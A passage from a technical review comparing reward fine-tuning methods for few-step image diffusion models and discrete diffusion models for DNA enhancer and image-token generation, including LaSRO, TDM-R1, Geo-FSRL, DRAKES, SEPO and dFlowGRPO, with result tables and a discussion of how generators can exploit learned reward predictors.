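LaSRO also outperformed a version that followed ImageReward's own gradient. The surrogate's gradient can't be more accurate than ImageReward's own, so its advantage must come from something else. It may be smoother, and it doesn't pass through the decoder. Jia and colleagues did not measure the angle between the two gradients, although they could have, since ImageReward is differentiable. Results worsened when they stopped updating the surrogate during fine-tuning, as one would expect if the generator's outputs drift away from the surrogate's training data.

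### TDM-R1: a reward for each step

*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four-step models and to rule-based rewards for object composition and text. Its generator, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, uses a deterministic sampler, which prevents an ordinary policy gradient but makes it easier to assign rewards to intermediate states. Each intermediate latent leads to exactly one finished image, so the image's reward is also the latent's exact reward. With a noisy sampler, the same latent could lead to both good and bad images, so one image's reward would be only a noisy estimate of the latent's reward. In an ablation, noisy sampling slowed training and lowered the final score.

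The surrogate is a diffusion model. It relies on the same relation as PRDP, in which the log-ratio between the optimal and pretrained models gives the reward, up to a scale factor and an unknown constant for each prompt. Luo and colleagues replace these two models with a trainable diffusion model and a reference model, so the surrogate scores a latent by how much more likely it is under the trainable model than under the reference. They approximate this ratio with denoising steps that start from noised copies of the latent.

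The surrogate learns from groups of 24 images per prompt. Images with above-average rewards form a positive group, and the rest form a negative group. Each image counts in proportion to the size of its advantage. The advantages for a prompt add up to zero, so the two groups have equal total weight and the unknown constant cancels. Training raises the positive group's weighted score relative to the negative group's.

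The generator's update follows the surrogate's gradient at each intermediate latent. A KL term keeps the distribution of the generator's latents close to that of the pretrained many-step model, without requiring individual trajectories to match. This term requires another network to track the generator's current distribution. TDM-R1 therefore needs several large networks during training, but only the generator remains afterwards.

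Luo and colleagues trained separate models on GenEval and on text rendering. The many-step models in the table used 80 network evaluations per image, and the others used four. The ImageReward scores were computed on images generated from DrawBench prompts, and ImageReward was not part of the training reward.

| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step, no fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
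| Many-step, Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | – | 1.03 |
| Many-step, Flow-GRPO on text | – | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Four-step, no fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Four-step, TDM-R1 on GenEval | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Four-step, TDM-R1 on text | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Within GenEval, counting rose from 0.49 to 0.88 and position from 0.23 to 0.93. Aesthetic scores, PickScore and DeQA stayed level or rose slightly, so these measures show no sign of reward hacking. Training on either task also slightly improved results on the other. Luo and colleagues also trained the 6-billion-parameter model Z-Image on HPSv3. It scored 9.90 with four evaluations, compared with 9.13 for the existing four-step version and 7.32 for the original model with 100 evaluations.

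When Luo and colleagues trained the surrogate in advance and then froze it, progress was slower and the final score was lower, as also happened in LaSRO. They also added a denoising-based reinforcement-learning loss directly to the distillation loss. The reward rose modestly at first, but the images became blurry and performance later fell.

Neither paper measures the error in the surrogate's gradient on a non-differentiable reward, where no exact gradient exists. Developers could compare the surrogate's gradient with finite differences of a smoothed reward. So far, the evidence that these gradients are useful is that training the generator with them raises the true reward.

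### Policy gradients with better-chosen noise

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, made policy gradients work in four steps without a surrogate. For a step from noise level t to a lower level s, they write the next state as

x_s = (1 − s)x̂_0 + βε̂ + αξ

Here x̂_0 and ε̂ are the network's estimates of the clean latent and the noise in x_t, ξ is fresh noise, and β no longer denotes the penalty weight. The total noise matches level s if α² + β² = s². Flow-GRPO's step doesn't satisfy this condition, and its excess noise grows with the square of the step length. With its default settings and ideal predictions, a step from noise level 0.75 to 0.5 has 73% too much noise variance, while a step from 0.75 to 0.725 has 0.3% too much.

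The condition still allows many ways to divide the noise. Flow-CPS, an earlier method, uses one proportion of old and fresh noise for all steps and finds it by trial and error. Wu and colleagues instead choose the division for which a given change in velocity changes the step's probability distribution least, as measured by the KL divergence:

β = s²(1 − t) / ( t(1 − s) )

With this choice, updates of the same size change the likelihood ratios less and are less likely to trigger clipping. For the step from 0.75 to 0.5, β is 0.17 and α is 0.47. The KL divergence at this step is only 2% larger with the best Flow-CPS setting tested, but 2.7 times as large with a setting that uses much less fresh noise.

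Their full method, Geo-FSRL, also rescales the loss so that steps of different lengths have comparable influence. They trained a four-step version of Qwen-Image on HPSv3, raising its score from 12.17 to 14.05, compared with 13.90 for Flow-CPS and 13.62 for Flow-GRPO. Without rescaling the policy gradient, Geo-FSRL scored 13.61 and Flow-CPS 13.69, so the choice of noise alone did not improve the result. In a blind test with five people and 20 image pairs, 58% of votes preferred Geo-FSRL to Flow-CPS overall, but the sample is too small to establish which is better.

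The advantage was larger for video. On a four-step version of Wan2.1, HPSv3 rose from 4.13 to 9.24 with Geo-FSRL, 8.15 with Flow-CPS and 7.29 with Flow-GRPO. These were all training rewards, so reward hacking could explain part of the gains.

The new noise rule does not remove every obstacle that Jia and colleagues identified. At the end of the last step, s is zero, so the condition allows no noise and the policy gradient still omits that step.

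### Results on similar four-step models

Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with LaSRO or TDM-R1, and the three papers used different base models. Lin and colleagues make a partial comparison possible, because they tested seven methods on a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model family that Luo and colleagues used.

Lin and colleagues' methods correct for a mismatch between few-step models and the usual losses. A few-step model predicts the average velocity over a long step, but AWM and DiffusionNFT need the velocity at the start of that step. If the velocity rises evenly from 1 at the clean end to 3 at the noisy end, where the step starts, the average is 2 but the required velocity is 3. The methods recover the required velocity either from how the average changes with the noise level or from an auxiliary network.

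The mixed reward in the table is the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, was not used in training, and differences below about 0.03 are not meaningful.

| Method | Text accuracy, 200 rounds | Mixed reward, 400 rounds | GenEval2 after mixed-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.498 | 1.450 | 0.363 |
| Policy gradient | 0.776 | 1.461 | 0.379 |
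| AWM | 0.802 | 1.477 | 0.363 |
| AWM, auxiliary network | 0.936 | 1.498 | 0.353 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.934 | 1.509 | 0.407 |
| DiffusionNFT, auxiliary network | 0.897 | 1.519 | 0.412 |
| ReFL | – | 1.623 | 0.452 |
| FewStepOPSD, a reward-gradient method | – | 1.641 | 0.463 |

DiffusionNFT's text accuracy peaked at about 0.945, almost the same as TDM-R1's 0.95. Reaching this accuracy in four steps therefore doesn't require a learned surrogate, and denoising losses can work once they use the right velocity. Without the correction, DiffusionNFT lowered the mixed reward to 1.440.

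TDM-R1 appears to have had fewer side effects. Training it on text raised ImageReward, whereas ImageReward had fallen from 1.233 to 0.887 by the time DiffusionNFT reached a text accuracy of 0.85. With AWM and the auxiliary network, ImageReward fell to 0.092 and HPSv3 fell from 12.86 to 5.05. However, Luo and colleagues measured ImageReward on general prompts, while Lin and colleagues used text prompts. The penalties for moving away from the original model also differed, so the surrogate may not explain why TDM-R1 had fewer side effects.

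When the whole reward was differentiable, its real gradient worked best. ReFL took 24 hours on eight GPUs to reach the scores in the table, while the policy gradient took 47 hours and barely improved the mixed reward.

The policy gradient also did poorly on video in Lin and colleagues' tests, where it lowered the combined training reward from 16.54 to 15.89. Wu and colleagues made large gains on the same base model, Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, at the same resolution and number of steps. They trained all the weights instead of low-rank adapters and used a different distillation method, so the noise rule is only one possible explanation for the difference. Even their Flow-GRPO baseline improved substantially, which suggests that Lin and colleagues' result is due more to the training set-up than to a general limit of policy gradients in four-step models.

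## DNA sequences and discrete diffusion: when the sampler cannot be differentiated

A learned surrogate gives the reward a gradient, but that gradient must still pass through the sample to reach the model's parameters. It can do so for images because their latents are continuous. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the model samples a letter at each position. Slightly raising the probability of A usually leaves the sampled letter unchanged and occasionally switches it, for example from C to A. The derivative of the letter with respect to the parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the pathwise estimator fails even when the reward is a smooth neural network.

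The score-function estimator avoids this problem, because the probability of choosing A changes smoothly even though the letter does not.

Researchers have tried both approaches for designing enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) makes the choice of letters approximately differentiable. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (Zekri and Boullé, 2025) uses a policy gradient. In both papers, the reward is a neural network's prediction of how active a 200-letter enhancer would be in HepG2 cells, a line of human liver cells.

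### Masking and restoring letters

Discrete diffusion replaces Gaussian noise with random changes to the letters. In the masked version, which both groups used, the forward process hides letters until every position is masked. The sequence ACGT might become A?GT, then A?G?, and finally ????. The network learns to predict the probability of each letter at every masked position in a partly masked sequence.

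The reverse process starts with a fully masked sequence and fills in a few positions at each step. If a fraction t of the process remains and the step has length h, the sampler fills each masked position with probability h/t, drawing the letter from the network's prediction. With 128 steps and 200 letters, the first step fills 1.6 positions on average, and the last step fills all that remain. A letter never changes once it is in place. Other discrete models corrupt the sequence with random letters instead of masks, and their samplers can revise a letter several times.

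### DRAKES: blending the letters

Wang and colleagues' method, DRAKES, starts from a way of drawing letters that separates the randomness from the parameters. The sampler adds random noise to the logarithm of each letter's probability and picks the letter with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each letter with exactly its own probability. Picking the highest total is the only step without a usable derivative.

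The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces that operation with a weighted blend of all the options. If π_k is the probability of option k and G_k is its noise, the share of k in the blend is

x̄_k = exp((log π_k + G_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + G_j)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Suppose the totals for A, C, G and T are −0.49, −0.10, −1.80 and −2.60. An ordinary sampler would pick C. At a temperature of 1, the blend is 51% C, 35% A, 9% G and 4% T. At 0.1, it is 98% C and 2% A. (The published algorithm omits the logarithm, presumably by mistake. Without it, a letter with a probability of 0.7 would win only 38% of the time if the other three had 0.1 each.)

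DRAKES passes such blends, which also include the mask, from one step to the next. The network can process them because it represents each letter as a list of numbers. The reward gradient then flows back through the steps as it does in DRaFT. DRAKES also adds a KL penalty.

The relaxed gradient is biased because the reward is computed on blends of letters rather than on real sequences. Suppose one position blends A and C, x is the share of A, and the reward model returns 4x(1 − x). A and C each earn 0 on their own, so the true gradient is 0. An equal blend earns 1, so the relaxed gradient pushes the two probabilities towards equality, even though this doesn't increase the reward on real sequences.

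Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient less reliable. At a temperature of 0.01, the blend is very sensitive to the parameters when two letters are almost tied and hardly responds otherwise, so a few samples contribute nearly all of the gradient, as with the steep ramp in the earlier threshold example.

Wang and colleagues used a base temperature of 1 and lowered it as sampling progressed, though keeping it constant gave similar results. At the last step, they gave the reward model the actual letters but used the blend's derivative in the backward pass, a technique called the straight-through estimator. This improved training because the reward model had learned from real sequences. The technique makes the reward value correct, but the gradient is still approximate.

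### SEPO: a policy gradient from probability ratios

Zekri and Boullé's method, SEPO (Score Entropy Policy Optimization), works with any reward that a program can compute. It is named after score entropy, a pretraining loss that trains a network to estimate probability ratios. For a sequence x, the output s_θ(x)_y estimates q(y)/q(x), where q is the model's distribution and y is a neighbour, a sequence that differs from x at one position. For example, a complete DNA sequence of length four has 12 neighbours among the 255 other possible sequences. Masked models can also provide this kind of ratio.

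The score-function estimator needs the gradient of log q(x), which the ratios provide indirectly. The logarithm of the ratio is log q(y) − log q(x). Averaged over all sequences y with weights q(y), the gradient of the first term is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. Only −∇log q(x) remains, so the policy gradient is

∇_θ E[R(x)] = −E[ R(x) Σ_{y≠x} q(y) ∇_θ log s_θ(x)_y ]

This formula is exact, but using it requires approximations. The sum covers every other sequence, while the network gives ratios only for neighbours. The weights q(y) are also unknown, so SEPO estimates each one by drawing four more sequences from around y and weighting them with the network's ratios. When Zekri and Boullé left out this extra sampling, predicted activity fell from 7.55 to 4.66. They attribute the drop to higher variance.

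The rest of SEPO resembles Flow-GRPO. It standardises rewards within groups of eight sequences, reuses each batch with importance weights, and clips those weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. A second version follows each sampling step with a corrector step, which masks a few letters and fills them in again to bring the sequence closer to the intended distribution. The corrector steps improve the samples but double the number of steps.

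### Results on enhancers

Both methods started from the same pretrained model, used the same reward predictor and sampled in 128 steps. The table gives the median activity predicted by a second model that neither method used in training. Accessibility is the percentage of sequences that a separate classifier predicts will lie in open chromatin, where proteins can reach the DNA. Active enhancers should lie in open chromatin. The 3-mer correlation is between the frequencies of three-letter combinations in the generated sequences and in the most active 0.1% of the measured sequences.

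| Method | Predicted activity | Accessibility | 3-mer correlation | Log-likelihood under pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 | −261.0 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 | −264.0 |
| DRAKES, no KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 | −281.6 |
| SEPO | 7.55 | 99.5% | 0.500 | −243.8 |
| SEPO with corrector steps | 7.64 | 99.9% | 0.638 | −248.2 |

SEPO scored higher on activity and accessibility, while DRAKES produced sequences much more like the most active natural enhancers. Part of this difference may come from the settings. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001 in DRAKES and 0.05 in SEPO, but SEPO rescales its rewards, so the weights are not comparable. DRAKES also passed gradients through 50 sampling steps, while SEPO truncated its gradient at 10 steps.

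In Wang and colleagues' own ablation, which allows a closer comparison, DRAKES with gradients through only 25 steps reached an activity of 6.17, an accessibility of 95.9% and a 3-mer correlation of 0.569. SEPO with corrector steps beat this version on all three. The policy gradient did well even though the reward was differentiable, which fits the idea that the relaxation reduces the reward gradient's usual advantage. But the results are for the final models only and don't show how many sequences each method needed to reach them.

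Backpropagating through more steps made DRAKES worse. With 75 steps, activity fell to 4.61 and accessibility to 52.8%. Clark and colleagues saw a similar decline with images. In DRAKES, the errors from blending may also build up along the chain.

*D-DOIT* (2026) reaches these scores without fine-tuning, by steering the pretrained model during sampling. It reports an activity of 6.19, an accessibility of 91.7% and a 3-mer correlation of 0.894. It is therefore possible to improve on DRAKES while staying close to natural enhancers.

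### Gaming the activity predictor

Like other learned surrogates, the activity predictor is unreliable on sequences unlike its training data, and fine-tuning can exploit its errors. It was trained on only part of a dataset of about 700,000 measured sequences. SEPO's median predicted activity of 7.55 should be treated with particular caution. The activity axis in Wang and colleagues' plot of real sequences is labelled only up to 6, so this median is probably higher than the activity of nearly all the predictor's training examples.

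To detect reward gaming, Wang and colleagues split the data by chromosome and trained one predictor on each half, using the first for fine-tuning and the second for evaluation. Each predictor's output had a correlation of at least 0.85 with measured activity on the half it had not seen. This check is limited because the two predictors may make the same mistakes. They share an architecture and initial weights, and Wang and colleagues point out that different chromosomes contain similar regions. Removing the KL penalty from DRAKES raised the score from the evaluation predictor, even though the other measures became worse.

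The accessibility classifier is a better check because it was trained on a different kind of measurement. When Wang and colleagues tested classifier guidance, it reached a predicted activity of 3.30, but the accessibility classifier labeled none of its sequences accessible. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025) also found that some methods combined fairly high predicted activity with poor accessibility. Almost all of SEPO's sequences pass this test, but the classifier is also a learned model and could be wrong about unusual sequences.

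The other two measures are harder to interpret. Zekri and Boullé argue that 3-mer correlation reflects superficial similarity rather than function. A designed enhancer need not resemble a natural one, but the predictors are most trustworthy when it does. The measure also does not capture naturalness in general, since the pretrained model scores −0.061 even though its sequences closely match the dataset as a whole.

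A high log-likelihood doesn't prove that a sequence is natural either. SEPO's sequences are more likely under the pretrained model than that model's own typical samples, which can happen when sequences are unusually repetitive. A very low log-likelihood is a clearer sign of a problem. DRAKES without the penalty scored below −277, which is what a 200-letter sequence would score if every letter had a probability of ¼.

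Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence of gaming in a protein task, where the model had to generate stable sequences that fold into a given shape. Without the KL penalty, a held-out predictor scored every sequence as more stable than the natural protein, but only 34% were predicted to fold correctly by a separate structure model. With the penalty, 86% were predicted to be more stable and 92% to fold correctly. Neither group tested its sequences in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether SEPO's higher scores correspond to more active enhancers.

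### dFlowGRPO: images made of tokens

Some image models also sample discrete tokens. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned FUDOKI, which represents a 384 by 384 image as 576 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. FUDOKI starts from random tokens instead of masks. At each step, it predicts a final token for every position, then either keeps each current token or replaces it with one closer to the prediction.

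Different predictions can lead to the same replacement, so the probability of a replacement is an average over all predictions. dFlowGRPO estimates this average from 24 sampled predictions, which requires no further network evaluations. With only one sample, the estimated importance weight does not depend on which token the sampler chose. Training with one sample took 4,100 updates to reach a PickScore of 22.47, whereas training with 24 samples reached 22.50 after 2,300 updates.

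The importance weight for a whole step is the product of the weights for its tokens. If each of the 576 weights were 1.01, the product would be about 308. dFlowGRPO therefore uses their geometric mean, which would be 1.01. The mean makes training more stable, but it is no longer an exact importance weight.

Training raised FUDOKI's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.93 without guidance, and a separate run raised PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00. With guidance, the original model already scored 0.77 on GenEval, so the practical improvement is smaller than the rise from 0.61 suggests. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the policy gradient did nearly as well with discrete sampling. Adding a KL penalty left the GenEval score at 0.93 and improved most measures of image quality, as it had for Flow-GRPO.

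How the method computes step probabilities mattered a great deal. Two policy-gradient methods that used a simpler approximation, developed for masked language models, collapsed when Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI with them on PickScore. None of the methods they compared used a reward gradient. Gumbel-softmax could not have helped with GenEval, whose checks are not differentiable, but PickScore is differentiable, so they could have used it to compare policy-gradient and reward-gradient methods directly on image tokens.
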